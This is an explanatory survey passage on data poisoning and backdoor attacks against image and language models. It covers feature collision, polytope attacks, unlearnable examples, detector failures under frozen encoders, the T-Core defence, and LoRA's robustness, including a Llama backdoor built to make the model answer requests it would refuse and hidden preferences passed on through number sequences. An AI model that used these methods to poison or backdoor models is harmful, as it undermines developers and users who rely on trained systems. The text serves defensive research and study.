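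The appearance of the poisoned photographs is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. In the end-to-end experiments, the objects in the photographs stayed recognisable even without explicit limits on appearance. Against the frozen encoder, the same method turned the photographs into noise, so such limits probably weaken the attack more when the encoder is frozen. To settle the question, researchers would have to attack the same network on CIFAR-10 with the same limits, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable.

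### Unlearnable examples

At ε = 0.03, the developer still has 50,000 clean images. With unlearnable examples, someone instead alters every training image slightly, so that a model trained on them learns little of use. That person may be protecting their own property. For example, photographers could add noise to their pictures before posting them, to make them useless to a company that trains on them without permission.

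Lu and colleagues tested error-minimising noise, a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2021. It chooses both the noise δ and the model to make the training loss small. For a frozen encoder, the problem is:

min over W and δ of L(φ(μ + δ); W)

The low loss is misleading. If the noise on every frog picture shares a pattern, a network can learn to recognise the pattern and ignore the frog. Test images don't have this noise, so the network does badly on them.

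| Training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, clean → altered | ResNet-50, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, random start | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.42% → 18.89% |
| All weights, pretrained start | 95.22% → 68.79% | 95.09% → 66.05% |
| Head only, frozen encoder | 89.71% → 82.16% | 93.03% → 85.15% |

The figures for a random start come from Huang and colleagues' experiments, and the rest are new. For the ResNet-18, starting from pretrained weights raised accuracy on altered data by about 49 points, and freezing the encoder raised it by another 13, so most of the resistance came from pretraining. The frozen model did better on altered data despite doing worse on clean data.

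#### Protection from freezing, or the wrong attack?

A frozen encoder limits the attacker because it can't learn new features that respond to the noise, so the head can only use existing features. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes a more specific mechanism for networks whose early layers are pretrained and frozen. Those layers respond mainly to the broad, slowly varying patterns of natural images and weaken noise that varies quickly from pixel to pixel. The noise therefore doesn't dominate the features the way it does in a network trained from scratch.

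If this account is right, the protection depends on the kind of noise, and an attacker could look for smoother patterns that pass through the frozen layers. The account is also unlikely to fully explain Lu and colleagues' results. They computed their noise with the frozen encoder in place, so their method could in principle have found patterns the encoder responds to.

Error-minimising noise may fail against a frozen encoder partly because it aims to lower the training loss. With a good encoder, an easy way to do that for a picture of a frog is to make its features more typical of frogs, and a head trained on these exaggerated features would still recognise ordinary frogs. This explanation is untested. If it is right, error-minimising noise is poorly suited to frozen encoders, and its failure is weak evidence about other kinds of noise.

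The choice of attack can greatly affect accuracy when the encoder is trainable. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on clean and altered CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 84.10% with clean data and 61.82% with error-minimising noise. Recomputing that noise with a pretrained model lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 59.84%. A new method, BAIT, designed for pretrained networks, lowered it to 14.40%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

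BAIT gives each class its own kind of noise. It repeatedly trains a copy of the network on correctly labeled images carrying their own class's noise, then adjusts the noise so that adding "truck" noise to a frog picture makes the copy predict "truck". The noise comes to outweigh the content of the picture, even though no pixel changes by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels. So pretrained, trainable networks resisted the older noise largely because of a weakness in that noise.

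Li and colleagues did not test BAIT on a fully frozen encoder, so it may not work equally well there. They froze each of the ResNet-18's four groups of layers in turn. Freezing either of the first two groups raised accuracy under several older methods, while BAIT stayed relatively effective. Freezing either of the last two lowered accuracy, so freezing part of a network can make the noise more effective than when every layer trains.

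These methods also need control of nearly the whole dataset. Accuracy was 14.40% when BAIT altered all the images and 71.88% when it altered 90%, compared with 67.57% from training on only the clean 10%. When BAIT altered 10% of the images, accuracy was 83.06%, about one point below the clean result. A developer who collects data from many sources is therefore fairly safe from unlearnable examples unless almost all the sources use them.

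### Why a stronger attack may exist

In their experiments, Lu and colleagues give the attacker almost as much knowledge as an attacker could have, but several of their design choices leave room for a stronger attack method.

The frozen-encoder experiments use one target head for each task and don't test others. The target head here has an accuracy of about 53%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the figure for directly inserted features reflects a moderately bad target, and an attacker could aim for a worse one. A less confident head might also be easier to reach, because its reachability threshold is lower.

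In the three-stage attack, the attacker also chooses the target features before searching for images that produce them. The algorithm lets the attacker then adjust the features towards ones that images can produce, but Lu and colleagues ran only one round. More rounds might find features that are slightly less harmful in theory but much easier to produce.

Mismatched labels may cause a further loss. Feature matching starts from the clean image whose features are closest to the target, and the poison keeps that image's label. If the target features were computed for the label "frog" but the closest image shows a truck, the poison is labeled "truck". Its gradient then differs from the one the attacker planned, even if its features match perfectly. This mismatch, rather than the encoder, could account for part of the gap between 53.10% and 83.41%.

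It is hard to find independent replications of these experiments, or stronger attacks that lower overall accuracy through a fully frozen encoder with a few per cent of poison. The 2026 work on unlearnable examples assumes that the poisoner controls most or all of the data. Without a certificate for the head, a developer can't treat an accuracy drop of 6 or 7 points as the most that 3% poison could cause.

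## Targeted errors and backdoors through a frozen encoder

Lu and colleagues needed 1,500 normal-looking poisoned images to lower the overall accuracy of a head on a frozen encoder by about 6 points. An attacker who wants just one particular image misclassified may need only one poisoned example.

### Feature collision

The standard demonstration comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker picks a target t, a test image that they cannot alter, and a base image b from the class they want the model to assign to it. They then search for an image x that minimises

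‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when x has nearly the same features as the target, and the second is small when x looks like the base image. If t shows a fish and b shows a dog, the finished poison looks like a dog but has features close to those of the fish. The attacker needs the encoder's weights for this search but doesn't need the clean training data, which gradient cancelling requires.

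After retraining, the head will call the fish a dog if five things are true:

1. The poison looks enough like a dog to enter the dataset with the label "dog".
2. The developer's encoder is the one the attacker used, so the poison and the target really do have similar features.
3. Those features stay the same during training.
4. Training fits the poison, which puts it on the dog side of the boundary.
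5. The target is closer to the poison than the poison is to the boundary.

The last condition follows from geometry. If the poison lies inside the dog region, 3 units from the boundary, every point within 3 units of it is also in the dog region, including a target 2 units away. A target 4 units away may be outside the region, depending on the direction.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, an image network whose encoder outputs 2,048 features. They froze the encoder and trained a head on 1,800 ImageNet photographs of dogs and fish. They ran the attack once for each of 1,099 test images, adding one poisoned photograph each time, and it always succeeded. The poisoned heads gave the wrong answer with a median confidence of 99.6%. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average, from 99.5%. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang had succeeded on 57% of targets in the same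 task.

The 100% success rate is partly due to the small dataset. The head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every label, even on unusual images. Shafahi and colleagues warn that such a rate isn't possible in general. The head in the running CIFAR-10 example has 5,130 trainable numbers and more than 50,000 training images, so it might leave one unusual image labeled "dog" on the wrong side of the boundary. An attacker would probably need several poisoned images there. Developers with a large encoder and few labels are the most exposed to a single poisoned image.

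### What changes when the encoder can learn

End-to-end training breaks the third condition. Shafahi and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 by updating all the pretrained weights of a small version of AlexNet, an older image network. Their poison was an image of a frog to which the pretrained network gave nearly the same features as a chosen airplane image. Retraining changed the network's early layers, and the poison's features moved back among those of the other frogs while the airplane's stayed among those of the other airplanes. The collision had depended on a flaw in the encoder, which training on the correctly labeled poison repaired.

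To keep the poison and the target together, the researchers laid a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, over each base image. They also varied the base images, so that the encoder would have to separate all of them from the target at once. With 50 such poisons, about 60% of attacks on bird pictures made the network classify the bird as a dog. For airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the 50 correctly classified airplanes with the lowest confidence. In a test on one target, the attack failed if the researchers left out the overlay, the search for colliding features or the variety of base images.

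The two attacks also change different parts of the model. With the encoder frozen, the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average. In end-to-end training it turned by a fraction of a degree, and the target's features moved across it instead.

The two experiments used different networks, datasets and numbers of poisons, so the gap between 100% and 60% doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. The researchers got better evidence by tracking the poison's features through training, where they saw them separate from the target's. The end-to-end network also started from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) claims the first successful clean-label attack on networks trained from random starting weights. It approximately solves the two-level problem instead of using feature collision.

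### When the attacker doesn't know the encoder

The second condition fails if the developer chose a different encoder. An image whose features match the target's in one encoder may have very different features from the target in another. An attacker can search for a poison whose features match the target's in several encoders at once, but each encoder adds hundreds or thousands of features to match. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that this search tends to make parts of the target visible in the poison. In their example, parts of a fish became visible in pictures of hooks, which a person checking the data would notice.

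Zhu and colleagues loosened the requirement. Their attack, the convex polytope, uses several poisons with the same label and places them around the target in feature space instead of on top of it. It relies on a fact about linear classifiers: every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the label "hook" also gives the target that label if, and only if, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features:

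φ(t) = c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₖφ(xₖ), with no negative weights and c₁ + … + cₖ = 1

One direction of the proof holds because a linear head's scores for a weighted average of points are the same weighted average of its scores for those points. If "hook" scores higher than every other class on each poison, it also does on any weighted average of the poisons. In the other direction, if the target lies outside the convex hull of the poisons, some flat boundary separates it from all of them.

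Suppose there is one feature, with poisons at 2 and 8 and the target at 5. Any boundary that leaves both poisons on the same side leaves the target there too, even though the target is 3 away from either poison, which would be a poor collision.

The attacker trains several substitute encoders on data like the victim's, then adjusts the poisons, typically five, until the target is inside or near the shape formed by their features in every encoder. The target can sit at a different place inside the shape in each encoder. The attacker hopes it will also be inside the shape in the victim's encoder, which the attacker has never seen. Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 50% with 1% of the training set poisoned.

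In 2021, Aghakhani and colleagues introduced a variant called the bullseye polytope, which sets all the weights to 1/k so that the target sits at the centre of the poisons. A target just inside the edge in the substitute encoders could easily fall outside it in the victim's, and a target at the centre is less likely to. The variant also takes much less computation, because the attacker no longer has to search for the weights and can stop sooner. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attack on one graphics card took about 100 seconds with the bullseye polytope and more than an hour with the convex polytope.

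### How often the attacks succeed

Success rates are hard to compare when one attack uses a single poisoned photograph among 1,801 and another poisons 1% of a larger dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, provided a common set of tests. Xu and colleagues cite it for a severe drop in success when attackers must use substitute models, so the convex polytope attack's success rate should not be taken as typical against an unknown encoder.

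Xu and colleagues object to averaging over randomly chosen targets, as both the benchmark and the original papers do. To sort targets by difficulty, they trained 100 clean models on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs each. For every test image, they recorded how often the models classified it correctly during training or, with a frozen encoder, the models' confidence in the correct class. They expected images with high scores to be hard to poison, since the predictions for those images hardly changed from one run to the next.

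For the frozen case, they took a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained a linear head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of them poisoned. They then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring test images, leaving out any that the clean models got wrong at the end of training.

| Attack through a frozen encoder | Success on hard targets | Success on easy targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
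| Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

Feature collision succeeded 28.4% of the time on easy targets, compared with 100% on dogs and fish, even though the attacker had about 25 poisoned images instead of one. Assuming the usual 512 features, the head still had more weights than training images, so a shortage of weights is unlikely to explain the difference. Other differences between the experiments could explain it, but nobody has separated their effects. The new task has ten classes, and the attack counts as a success only if the head gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. The images are also tiny, and Lu and colleagues had found it hard to give images of that size chosen features without changing them visibly.

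The bullseye polytope attack does far better under the same conditions. It succeeds about half the time even when the attacker has to use the hardest targets.

Poisoning can also work when the whole network is trained. Gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, doesn't need fixed features because it chooses poison whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would make the model misclassify the target. Xu and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, using 100 airplane pictures and trying each of the nine wrong classes. Its average success rate was 78.94%. About 59% of the picture and wrong-class pairs succeeded in every trial, while about 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. The bullseye polytope attack was weaker in this setting. Against a VGG-13 image network trained from scratch, it never succeeded on hard targets and succeeded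 about two-thirds of the time on easy ones.

Adding more poison did little to offset the difficulty of a target. In a small test with gradient matching, attacks on ten hard targets succeeded in 63.8% of trials at 1% poison and 72.5% at 5%. Attacks on ten easy targets succeeded in 70% of trials at only 0.1% poison.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers use these scores to decide which inputs to protect, for example by having a person check the least stable predictions. This requires having the inputs in advance, so it suits a fixed list of faces or files better than a stream of new photographs. The scores also failed to predict difficulty on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 training images per class.

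### Why freezing can help one attack and hinder another

Feature collision works better when the encoder is frozen. Lu and colleagues concluded that indiscriminate attacks with normal-looking images work worse in that setting. Both can be true because the attackers need different things from the encoder.

A targeted attacker has to get one point misclassified as a chosen class. This means satisfying one inequality when there are two classes and nine when there are ten, since the chosen class must score higher than each of the others. An indiscriminate attacker who uses gradient cancelling has to make the poison's gradient cancel the clean data's gradient for all 5,130 parameters of the head.

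The boundary may still move a lot in a targeted attack, as the 23-degree turn shows. It can do this without harming other predictions if it turns in a direction where clean images hardly vary. There are many such directions with 2,048 features and 1,801 images. For example, suppose a head's score is its first feature, which is about 5 for dogs and −5 for fish, and the second feature stays between −1 and 1 for almost every image. The target is an unusual fish at (−5, 20). If training on the poison adds a weight of 0.42 on the second feature, the boundary turns by about 23 degrees and the target's score rises from −5 to 3.4, so the head classifies it as a dog. The scores of ordinary images change by no more than 0.42.

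The reachability threshold τ gives a rough measure of the difference in difficulty. Xu and colleagues calculated it for parameters that misclassify a single CIFAR-10 image, which they made by taking one gradient step from a clean ResNet-18, just large enough to change the image's predicted label. Their averages for different pairs of classes range from about 0.0004 to 0.0034. The low-accuracy ResNet-18 that Lu, Kamath and Yu had used as a target had a τ of 1.29 by the two-class formula, or about 0.33 by the ten-class one. Even the lower value is roughly a hundred times the highest of Xu and colleagues' averages. Both networks were trained end to end, so this comparison reflects the attackers' different aims and doesn't measure the effect of freezing.

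Small errors also matter less in a targeted attack. A colliding poison still works if its features are closer to the target's than to the decision boundary. The attacker also knows that at least one real image, the target itself, produces the desired features, a guarantee that gradient cancelling lacks.

Freezing the encoder therefore helps a targeted attacker because it preserves the collision. It restricts an indiscriminate attacker to the features that acceptable images have, but evidence is mixed on whether this makes the attack harder overall.

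### Backdoors in the downstream data

To plant a backdoor through the downstream data, an attacker has to teach the head to respond to the trigger using only the output of an encoder that was never trained on that trigger.

In a simplified picture, adding the trigger to an image shifts its features by about the same amount each time:

φ(T(x)) ≈ φ(x) + v

where T(x) is the image with the trigger and v is the shift. A head can learn the backdoor by raising the chosen class's weights in the direction of v. The attacker therefore needs one consistent direction and, unlike in feature collision, doesn't need to know where any particular test image lies.

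Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works when only the downstream data contain the backdoor. They froze a clean ResNet-18 encoder pretrained on STL-10, a set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10's, and trained a three-layer head on CIFAR-10. Poisoned images made up 20% of the chosen class, or about 1,250 images in a dataset of just over 50,000. They tried the classic attacks BadNets, which stamps a small pattern on each poisoned image and changes its label, and Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image.

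The backdoors worked on 92.21% and 89.12% of test images with the trigger, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 85%. A clean, frozen encoder therefore gave almost no protection, even though Zhang and colleagues' attacker didn't know which encoder the developer used.

### Why detectors lose their signal

Many tools for finding backdoored training data use the features in a trained network's last hidden layer. They rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster there, or at least standing out. Zhang and colleagues tested six of these detectors after training only the head. For each detector, they removed the examples it flagged, trained a new head on the rest and measured the backdoor again.

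| Detector | BadNets poison found | BadNets success afterwards | Blended poison found | Blended success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.21% | – | 89.12% |
| STRIP | 6.08% | 87.16% | 6.00% | 83.01% |
| Activation clustering | 71.92% | 76.02% | 0.00% | 82.48% |
| Spectral signatures | 49.76% | 59.24% | 64.48% | 39.21% |
| SPECTRE | 22.16% | 74.80% | 29.44% | 68.60% |
| Confusion training | 0.00% | 92.21% | 0.00% | 89.12% |
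| ASSET | 32.16% | 64.68% | 22.88% | 87.10% |

Activation clustering found 72% of the BadNets poison, but the remaining 350 or so images were enough to keep the backdoor working three times out of four. Spectral signatures did best overall but discarded 37% of the clean images. Confusion training and ASSET did poorly even though each had 1,000 images known to be clean.

When the whole network trains on poisoned data, it can lower its loss by learning the trigger as a strong, separate feature, which pulls the poisoned examples away from the clean ones. With a frozen encoder, the poisoned images keep their original features, and the head's hidden layers can only rework those. Zhang and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions after each kind of training. A clear gap separated poisoned from clean examples when every weight was trainable, but it blurred or disappeared when only the head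 was. They report detection rates for head-only training but not for full training, so the plots only suggest how much signal the detectors lost.

A head can pick out the trigger even though a clustering method can't. Suppose that each of 512 features varies with a standard deviation of 1, and that the trigger shifts images by 3 in one direction. A head that uses only that direction can classify about 93% of each group correctly with a boundary halfway between them. But the typical distance between two clean images is √1,024 = 32, and between a clean and a poisoned one it is √1,033 ≈ 32.1, so a method that groups images by distance can barely separate them.

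Methods that detect poison from the training loss have a related problem. Confusion training trains the model simultaneously on the suspect data and on trusted images with random wrong labels. This should make the model unlearn the real classes and keep only the backdoor, so the poisoned examples should have the lowest loss. But a head on good frozen features has too little freedom to unlearn the real classes, so many clean images also keep a low loss.

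Other defences assume that a network learns a backdoor faster than real classes. One of them, Anti-Backdoor Learning, isolates the examples learned fastest and trains the model to forget them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the head learned BadNets poison about as fast as clean data and Blended poison more slowly. On a traffic-sign dataset with BadNets poison, the 392 examples that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated at its mildest setting included no poison. Accuracy fell from 77.51% to 46.70%, and the backdoor still worked 64.92% of the time.

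The researchers who ran these comparisons were also proposing a competing defence, and most of the detectors they tested came from work on networks trained end to end. The results are a good reason not to use those detectors unchanged on a frozen encoder, though versions designed for one might do better.

### Starting from what looks clean

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, Trusted Core Bootstrapping or T-Core, turns the search around. Finding a few examples that are almost certainly clean is easier than finding every poisoned one. T-Core then builds a model outwards from those examples in four steps:

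1. It selects 1% of each class as seeds. A seed must belong to the largest cluster of its class in each of several layers, and T-Core prefers images whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer.
2. It enlarges this set with confusion training used in reverse. The examples with the lowest loss are a mixture, but those with the highest loss are nearly all clean, so T-Core adds those.
3. It looks for suspicious channels in the encoder. It adjusts the normalisation layers until the model performs badly, then learns which channels help most to restore accuracy on the clean set. It marks the 10% that help least as untrusted.
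4. It resets those channels and trains them together with a new head, adding examples that fit the growing model until it has used 90% of the dataset.

The first step assumes that poison is a minority in every class. In 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and amount of poison, the seeds contained no poison. For CIFAR-10, the second step enlarged the set to 5,000 images, of which at most two were poisoned in any of the seven attacks tested.

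Against Blended on CIFAR-10, the full procedure cut the backdoor's success rate from 89.12% to 5.90%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 84.84% to 87.35%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the retrained channels. Retraining them means the encoder is no longer fully frozen, so part of the gain comes from relaxing that restriction. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, T-Core cut the success rate of BadNets from 92.85% to 3.86%, but accuracy fell from 85.06% to 80.46%. It also kept success rates below 10% when the backdoor was in the encoder, or in both the encoder and the training data.

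T-Core took only about 18 minutes and 5.3 gigabytes of graphics memory on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Accuracy falls more on small datasets, because T-Core leaves out a tenth of the examples and has fewer clean ones to start from. In one test with 5,000 labelled images and a backdoored encoder, accuracy dropped from 76.58% to 55.23%. A hospital with 1,300 labelled X-rays could also lose a lot of accuracy.

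T-Core's protection also depends heavily on when it stops adding examples. Against Blended, stopping at 90% of the dataset let in 13 poisoned images, and the backdoor worked 5.90% of the time. Stopping at 95% let in 88, and the backdoor worked 79.38% of the time. A developer who doesn't know how much poison there is has no sure way to choose between the two stopping points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested T-Core against an attacker who knows how it picks its seeds and has both the encoder and the dataset. This attacker designs a trigger that makes images' features resemble those of the chosen class's seeds in several layers at once. When the trigger could change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, the backdoor worked 13.42% of the time after the defence. At 16 levels, 38 poisoned images passed as seeds and the backdoor worked 92.52% of the time.

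## Partly frozen models: adapters, low-rank updates and unfrozen layers

Many developers train more than the model's head but far less than the whole network. Some unfreeze the last few layers, while others keep every original weight frozen and train small additions.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, replaces a frozen weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + sBA

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and training changes only B and A. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, and s is a fixed scale, usually written α/r. For a 4096×4096 matrix and r = 8, B and A together hold 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers. W₀ holds about 16.8 million, so LoRA trains 0.39% as many.

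An adapter in the narrower sense is a small trainable network between two frozen layers. An adapter that reduces 4,096 features to 64 and expands them back to 4,096 has about 524,000 weights. Prompt tuning trains only a few vectors placed before the input. For example, 20 vectors of length 4,096 add 81,920 trainable numbers.

### When low-rank training comes to rest

Let G be the gradient of the training loss, over clean and poisoned data together, with respect to the full matrix W. Full training settles where G = 0. LoRA updates B and A instead, and their gradients are GAᵀ and BᵀG, up to the scale s. It therefore rests when

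GAᵀ = 0 and BᵀG = 0

This condition is weaker than requiring G = 0. In a 2×2 example with rank 1, let B be the column (1, 0) and A the row (1, 0). Then GAᵀ is the first column of G, and BᵀG is the first row. Both can be zero while the bottom-right entry of G is 5. Full training would keep changing the corresponding weight, but LoRA training stops.

For the 4096×4096 matrix at rank 8, the two conditions normally amount to 65,472 independent equations instead of 16.8 million. As with a frozen encoder, an attacker who uses gradient cancelling has far fewer equations to satisfy but a narrower choice of targets. With LoRA, the targets must have the form W₀ + sBA. Because LoRA's training problem isn't convex, even exact cancellation doesn't guarantee that training ends at the target.

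The restricted set of targets may still allow a backdoor. Suppose a direction v is absent from a layer's clean inputs but present whenever the trigger is, and an output direction u pushes the model towards the attacker's answer. The rank-one update uvᵀ then leaves the layer's output unchanged on clean inputs and adds u on triggered ones. Rank limits how many independent changes an update can make to a layer, but not their size, and a backdoor may need only one such change. Having fewer trainable parameters therefore doesn't by itself make a model more robust.

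### Unfreezing some of the layers

Parameter counts can also be misleading when a developer unfreezes whole layers. A ResNet-18's later layer groups are much larger than its early ones, so freezing the first two of the four groups still leaves about 94% of the weights trainable.

Feature collision depends more on where the frozen part ends. If a poisoned image and its target have identical values at the last frozen layer, every trainable layer above receives the same input from both and cannot separate them. If they match only at a later, trainable layer, training can separate them, as in Shafahi and colleagues' end-to-end test. An attacker who knows where the frozen part ends should therefore aim for a match at the last frozen layer.

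Unfreezing more layers makes that match harder. In the version of ResNet-18 commonly used for CIFAR-10, the second group outputs 32,768 numbers, more than ten times the number of pixel values the attacker can adjust. An exact match is then unlikely, although an approximate one might be enough.

### New backdoors under LoRA and full training

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full training on the same poisoned data. They used BERT-large, a language model from 2018, on six two-class text tasks, with a LoRA rank of 8 and five runs per setting. For the backdoor attack, they added a trigger to a share of the training texts and changed those texts' labels to the attacker's class.

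LoRA resisted the backdoor better than full training on most tasks, by up to 30% on film-review sentiment (SST-2) and duplicate-question detection (QQP). On a grammar task, the two methods performed about equally. LoRA's advantage also varied with the attack. When writing style triggered the backdoor, accuracy was 85.51% with LoRA and 75.34% with full training. When the backdoor was planted through the instructions, accuracy was 53.13% with LoRA and 51.37% with full training, so neither method offered much protection.

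Liang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a more recent model that generates text, on data that was 2% poison. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer requests it would normally refuse.

| Backdoor method | Success, full training | Success, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.91% | 84.85% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.93% | 88.89% |
| VPI | 86.87% | 84.85% |

LoRA did better each time, but chance could easily produce differences this small. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/99, which suggests that the test used 99 prompts and that the differences were six, four and two prompts.

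Two other papers also found that attacks worked better when more parameters were trained. In *SCOUT* (2025), which proposes a defence for language models, full training raised accuracy on clean data by 6.3 points on average but also made backdoors more effective. *Poison with Style* (2026) attacked a model that writes code, and the attack succeeded more often as the LoRA rank rose from 4 to 32.

LoRA is still a poor defence. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), a small language model learned a backdoor from 5% clean-label poison through rank-8 updates to only the query and value matrices in each attention layer. The backdoor worked 87.62% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that average success rose from 31.1% with 15 poisoned examples to 93.9% with 24. With around 22 examples, success depended heavily on which ones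 the attacker had chosen.

Liang and colleagues explain LoRA's advantage through its first training steps. B starts at zero and A at small random values, so the first step changes the weight matrix in proportion to GAᵀA, whereas full training would use the gradient G itself. Multiplying by AᵀA removes every part of the gradient outside A's r directions. A backdoor needs triggered and clean examples to change the weights in different directions, and LoRA allows fewer directions.

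This theory assumes an infinitely wide network. It predicts that smaller starting values in A strengthen resistance to backdoors and weaken resistance to untargeted poisoning. The experiments supported the first prediction, but the starting values hardly affected resistance to untargeted poisoning.

### Flipped labels

When Liang and colleagues tested untargeted poisoning by flipping labels at random, the ranking reversed, and LoRA lost more accuracy than full training. The gap was small on SST-2 but larger on QQP and on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and it widened as the share of flipped labels grew. They also varied the rank from 4 to 512 and found that accuracy on poisoned data dropped markedly when the rank was below a threshold, about 16 on SST-2. Higher ranks made the model more resistant to flipped labels but more vulnerable to backdoors.

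Other research suggests the opposite. Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA, adapters and prompt tuning were generally more robust than full training when 20–60% of labels were wrong, according to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026). They attributed this to the methods' limited capacity to memorise. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) notes that this limited capacity also made it harder to learn from clean examples.

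*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) offers a theory for this resistance. A rank-r update to a d×k matrix has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, so it cannot fit every possible labelling of more training examples than that. For the 4096×4096 matrix at rank 8, the limit is 65,472 examples. Many downstream datasets are smaller, and developers usually adapt dozens of matrices at once, so the theorem often places no limit on memorisation in practice. It also concerns arbitrary labels, whereas a backdoor is a regular pattern that a low-rank update can learn.

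Steele also argues that LoRA learns the pattern shared by clean examples first and memorises wrong labels later, so training length might explain part of the conflict. Liang and colleagues trained for at most 10,000 steps of eight examples, or 80,000 examples in total. QNLI has about 105,000 training examples and QQP about 364,000, so if they used the full datasets, training used each example about once at most. Memorising wrong labels is therefore unlikely to explain the damage on these datasets. LoRA may have learned more slowly from noisy data and needed more steps, whereas the studies that favour LoRA concern memorisation over longer training. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

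### A hidden preference that low rank strengthens

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" language model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 25,800 of those sequences. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full training and 87% of the time after rank-1 LoRA.

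The effect wasn't specific to LoRA. With 10,000 sequences, students at rank 256 barely acquired the preference, but with a penalty on large weights they acquired it about as strongly as an unpenalised student at rank 8. In a related test, the teacher answered ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed every answer that referred to its preference. Students trained with LoRA again acquired the preference more strongly at every rank than students given full training.

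These results conflict with the backdoor findings, but the two kinds of poison differ. All the student's data came from the biased teacher, whereas a backdoor appears in a few per cent of examples as an exception to the rest. Constraining the update may favour one simple change that fits all the data slightly better, such as a preference for cats, over an exception that helps with only a few examples. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that the amount of constraint at which a bias transfers best depends on how complex the bias is.

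The learning rate could also account for part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues tuned it separately at each rank and reported the rate that gave the strongest preference, excluding students whose writing had become incoherent. With this tuning, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, whereas an earlier study had found that it first rose with rank and then fell. Liang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for low-rank LoRA than for high-rank LoRA and full training, so the learning rate also varies in their comparisons by rank.

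The scale s can also change with rank. Feng and colleagues mostly set α = r, which keeps s at 1, but if a developer fixes α at 16, s falls from 4 at rank 4 to about 0.03 at rank 512. Feng and colleagues also adapted all the attention and feed-forward matrices, while *CSO-LLM* adapted only two kinds of matrix.

Results can also differ between models. Li and colleagues tested a backdoor that should carry over from one language to others. Earlier work had reported near-perfect success on larger models, but the attack failed completely on the 1 to 4 billion parameter models they tried.

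### Backdoors already in the frozen weights

In all these comparisons, the poison is in the downstream data. If the backdoor is already in the pretrained weights, full training can overwrite it, while LoRA can only add a correction.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) compares the two on language models whose backdoors worked at least 95% of the time before downstream training. The figures below, which it takes from a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, show how often the backdoor still worked after training on clean data. CR contains product reviews, and CoLA is a grammar task.

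| Model and trigger | SST-2, full / LoRA | CR, full / LoRA | CoLA, full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.63% / 99.70% | 43.17% / 92.58% | 99.62% / 100% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.24% / 100% | 27.72% / 84.20% | 100% / 100% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.75% / 99.74% | 46.08% / 99.93% | 99.86% / 100% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.35% / 87.09% | 20.30% / 98.82% | 98.33% / 99.81% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.66% / 100% | 99.58% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
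| LLaMA, sentence | 14.19% / 100% | 90.23% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

LoRA never brought the backdoor below 84%. Full training often weakened it, but barely did so on CoLA. Clean data don't contain the trigger, so the training loss doesn't penalize the backdoor, and full training removes it only as a side effect of other changes.

Luong and Chen argue that LoRA's updates fail mainly because they are too small and point in unhelpful directions, and that low rank is not the main cause. For a linear classifier, they derive a scale above which the update overrides the backdoor:

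s\* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the most that the pretrained matrix and the update can stretch an input. ρ_bd measures the backdoor's strength, and ρ_eff measures how much more the update responds to the clean task than to the trigger. With ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_eff = 0.25, σ_pre = 20 and σ_Δ = 1, the threshold is 40, while common settings (α = 16, r = 8) give a scale of 2. (The printed assumption bounds the backdoor's strength from below, but the proof needs a bound from above, so ρ_bd has to be read as its exact strength.)

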